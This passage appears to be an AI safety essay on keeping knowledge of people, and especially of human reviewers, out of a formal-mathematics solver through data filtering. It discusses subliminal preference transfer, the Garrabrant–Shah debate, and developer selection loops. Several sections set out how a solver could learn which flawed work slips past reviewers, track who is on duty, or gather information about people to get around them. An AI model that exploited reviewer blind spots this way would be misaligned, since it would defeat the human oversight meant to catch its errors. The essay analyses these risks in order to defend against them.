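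This kind of selection works across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using a small model to pick 25,000 preference pairs out of 740,000 for their link to flattery or to harmful behaviour. Training on these pairs increased the chosen trait in every student model tested, including models unlike the one that picked them. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that ordinary-looking text can also pass positive sentiment about New York City and Stalin between families.

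*Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the mathematician's choice among four correct proofs. Kim and colleagues made eight nearly identical versions of each of 8,000 photographs, with slightly different cropping, colour and compression. A group of models trained to prefer owls and a neutral group each picked the version that best fitted a caption written by a person. Kim and colleagues then trained new models on the chosen versions with the same captions and asked them to pick a favourite from eight animals, without showing them any images.

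| Model | Chose the owl after neutral selection | Chose the owl after selection by owl-lovers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 28.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Most of these increases are small, but a more sensitive measure, based on the probability of each answer, showed a shift toward owls in all four. On that measure, students of the owl-loving models scored higher than students trained on randomly changed selections in 235 of 240 comparisons. So a choice among almost identical items can carry information unrelated to the items. But the selecting models and their students again shared a base model, and the selectors were not people.

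For a solver, the main risk here is in how developers clean old data. They often use a language model to judge which documents are good enough to train on. If that model is an earlier version of the solver that has already learned from users' choices, its selection could pass some of their preferences on to the new version, even when every document dates from before 2022. A fixed rule, such as keeping every file that compiles, would avoid this.

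All of these student models started with some prior knowledge. According to one interpretation, in lecture notes from MIT, subliminal effects strengthen tendencies a model already has rather than teaching it something entirely new. Web training data includes text about owls and flattery, so a solver trained only on formal proofs would have much less for such signals to strengthen than a model trained on the web.

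### The dispute over hiding people from an AI

In 2021, well before most of these experiments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. Hiding information about people would make that prediction harder, but Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable, since anything people make carries information about how they reason and which concepts they find natural. He thought moderate leakage might be fine but was uncomfortable relying on that. More broadly, he objected to making safety depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from systems that keep improving, which he compared to "security through obscurity", or protecting a computer system by keeping its design secret.

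The filtering experiments only partly support Christiano. From Maiwald and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, the score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Filtering therefore held the larger models back more, and Rathi and Radford saw the same trend with medicine, but the filtered models still improved with size. Scale would strengthen a safety argument that relies on a solver knowing less about people than an ordinary model does, but weaken one that relies on its knowledge staying below a fixed level. The independent audit relies on the second kind of argument, because reviewers don't become harder to fool as models grow.

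Christiano also pointed out that even an AI that starts with no information about people can learn how they see the world from training on their answers. A solver that trains only against a proof checker gets no such answers. AI outputs that people chose to adopt would give it similar information, so this objection is also a reason to filter them out.

It is also hard to check whether the filtering has kept knowledge of people out of the solver. A developer could train a small program, called a probe, to predict human choices from the solver's internal activity. But a successful probe may have learned about people from its own training examples instead of from the solver. Training the same probe on an untrained network gives a baseline for how much it learns from those examples alone. A probe too weak to learn about people by itself may also miss knowledge that the solver stores in a complicated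 form.

In a 2021 debate with Garrabrant, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah's main claim was that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and less on where its feedback comes from. A physics system needs to know little about people even if people train it, while a marketing system needs to know a lot however it is trained. If he is right, a provenance filter can do little to keep a code solver that builds shopping websites from modeling people. The filter has a better chance in formal mathematics, where a designer can define success without mentioning people.

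During the conversation, Shah agreed that process-level feedback, in which people judge how a system reached its results as well as the results themselves, is an exception because it contains much more information about people. Using numbers he said were made up, he guessed that it might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but in a sales system by only 1%.

This concession strengthens the case for filtering out adopted proofs. When a mathematician picks one of four valid proofs, the choice is entirely about how the solver reached the result, so it is a form of process-level feedback. By Shah's reasoning, mathematics is also a field where such feedback adds proportionally the most.

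Garrabrant argued for keeping human models out of AI systems because doing so makes oversight easier. If a system has no reason to think about people, an overseer who finds it doing so can stop it. But if its work requires modelling people, the overseer must distinguish harmless modelling from the beginnings of manipulation, which Garrabrant thought was far harder. He was not confident that a system without human models would be safer overall, but he argued that its risks were different in kind from those of closely supervised systems and that researchers should explore both. Kumar and Garrabrant had already complained in 2019 that practical work on AI without human models was neglected, since most work that avoided them was theoretical.

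Shah thought close oversight was much more likely to lead to a workable plan. He agreed that an AI restricted to science might carry less risk while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but he was more worried about one that was much smarter. A system with goals of its own could seek more resources, find that people stood in the way, and quickly learn about them. Filtering the training data would not prevent this, because the system would gather the information itself.

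The leakage from old technical data weakens Garrabrant's argument but doesn't defeat it. A solver that chooses lemma sizes to suit human readers is modelling people slightly as part of its ordinary work, so an overseer can't treat every trace of human modelling as a warning sign. Cruder traces would still be warning signs, such as a group theory solver keeping track of which reviewer is on duty. Kumar and Garrabrant also write that if human modelling is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. But they also argue that less information about people makes bugs less dangerous, which gives even an imperfect filter some value.

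### What adopted outputs show about reviewers

Adopted outputs contain evidence of what gets past people when they review AI work, which data from before AI mostly lacks. This is the best argument for filtering out these outputs, even though they account for a small part of what a solver could learn about people.

Reviewers developed their habits on human authors. Someone who writes a clear introduction and handles the notation well usually understands the proof, so a busy referee may check the details less closely. A language model can write an equally clear introduction for a theorem whose formal statement is subtly wrong. If reviewers accept such work into a library, the next solver can learn what kind of presentation gets accepted. A paper from 2015 can't show how reviewers respond to this mismatch, because authors then rarely wrote so fluently about things they did not understand.

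The protein experiments give this argument some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the loss was largely limited to those families, and training on the remaining families did little to make up for it. If human review works the same way, examples of people reviewing people would be a poor substitute for examples of people reviewing AI. Evidence about AI review also comes from a limited set of files, so it is more like the precise knowledge that filtering removes well than like general mathematical taste.

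Old data contains a great deal about how people review work. Refereed journals show what referees accepted, and arXiv often has versions of a paper from before and after the referees' comments. Public code repositories have years of proposed changes in which reviewers explain why they accepted or rejected someone's work. A developer who removes adopted AI outputs but keeps old review threads has kept the stronger record of reviewers' standards, because adopted outputs usually come without the rejected alternatives or the reasons for the choice.

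Old data shows which mistakes reviewers miss. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. A 2012 release of the security library OpenSSL lacked a length check, and a reviewer had missed the omission. The resulting flaw, Heartbleed, went undiscovered for about two years. A model trained on both the mistakes and their corrections could learn what a convincing error looks like.

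The filter's value therefore depends on how much a solver could learn about reviewers from old data alone. In the earlier audit example, half of the designs are good and reviewers approve 90% of those. The table extends that example by varying how many of the bad designs reviewers approve. The figures are invented.

| What the AI has learned from | Bad designs approved | Good designs among those approved |
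|---|---|---|
| Nothing about reviewers | 10% | 90% |
| Old data, if it teaches little about AI review | 20% | 82% |
| Old data, if it teaches most of what matters | 50% | 64% |
| Old data and adopted outputs | 60% | 60% |

Compared with no filter, a perfect filter raises the share of approved designs that are good by 22 percentage points in the second row but only 4 in the third. Nobody seems to have measured which row is more realistic.

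Both could be right for different kinds of flaw. Referees have missed unproved steps and wrong signs for centuries, so a solver trained on old data would probably still learn most of what it could about hiding those. Mistakes in formal statements are a newer problem, and data from before 2022 contains relatively little formal mathematics from which a solver could learn how often people notice them. The filter should help most with these mistakes, which a proof checker can't catch.

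Filtering is more likely to work if the developer also removes review material from the old data. Referee reports, review threads, votes on question-and-answer sites and lists of corrections are usually easy to identify by source. Removing them loses some technical knowledge, since a solver can learn from corrections which arguments fail. The loss should be smaller for formal mathematics, because the checker can reject faulty arguments by itself.

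### Selection that happens outside the data

Filtering training data does not affect Kumar and Garrabrant's slow outer loop, in which developers read a solver's outputs, fix what looks wrong and release the version they like best.

Suppose 50% of new versions have no serious flaw, 40% have a flaw that the developers can see, and 10% have one that they can't. The developers discard every version with a visible flaw. Of the remaining versions, about 17% have a hidden flaw. The developers were right to discard the others, and the released version is more likely to be sound than a random new version. But they can't learn anything more about the remaining risk from their own inspection, because every remaining version passed it.

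Developers can also transfer their taste by choosing among versions. Picking the best of 16 versions provides up to 4 bits of information. A hundred such choices over a project could provide up to 400 bits, about as much as 10,000 adopted proofs in the earlier example, at about 0.04 bits each. In practice the developers would provide much less, because many of their choices depend on speed or accuracy rather than taste.

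Developers could reduce this influence by choosing versions automatically, for example by how many theorems each one proves from a fixed list. People would still choose the list, but they would not be rewarding proofs that look good to them. Debugging is harder to automate, because somebody has to notice that an output is strange. As a precaution, a separate group of reviewers could stay out of debugging and examine only the final version, so that the developers' repairs have not already adapted the solver to those reviewers' blind spots.

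The solver can also learn about people from what they give it during use. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about the removed biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Similarly, a solver could pick up a mathematician's preferences from the files open in a session, or from a request to make the last proof more readable, even if those preferences were absent from its training data. For work where the audit matters most, the developer could give the solver only a formal statement and a list of permitted lemmas, and start each problem with no memory of the previous one.
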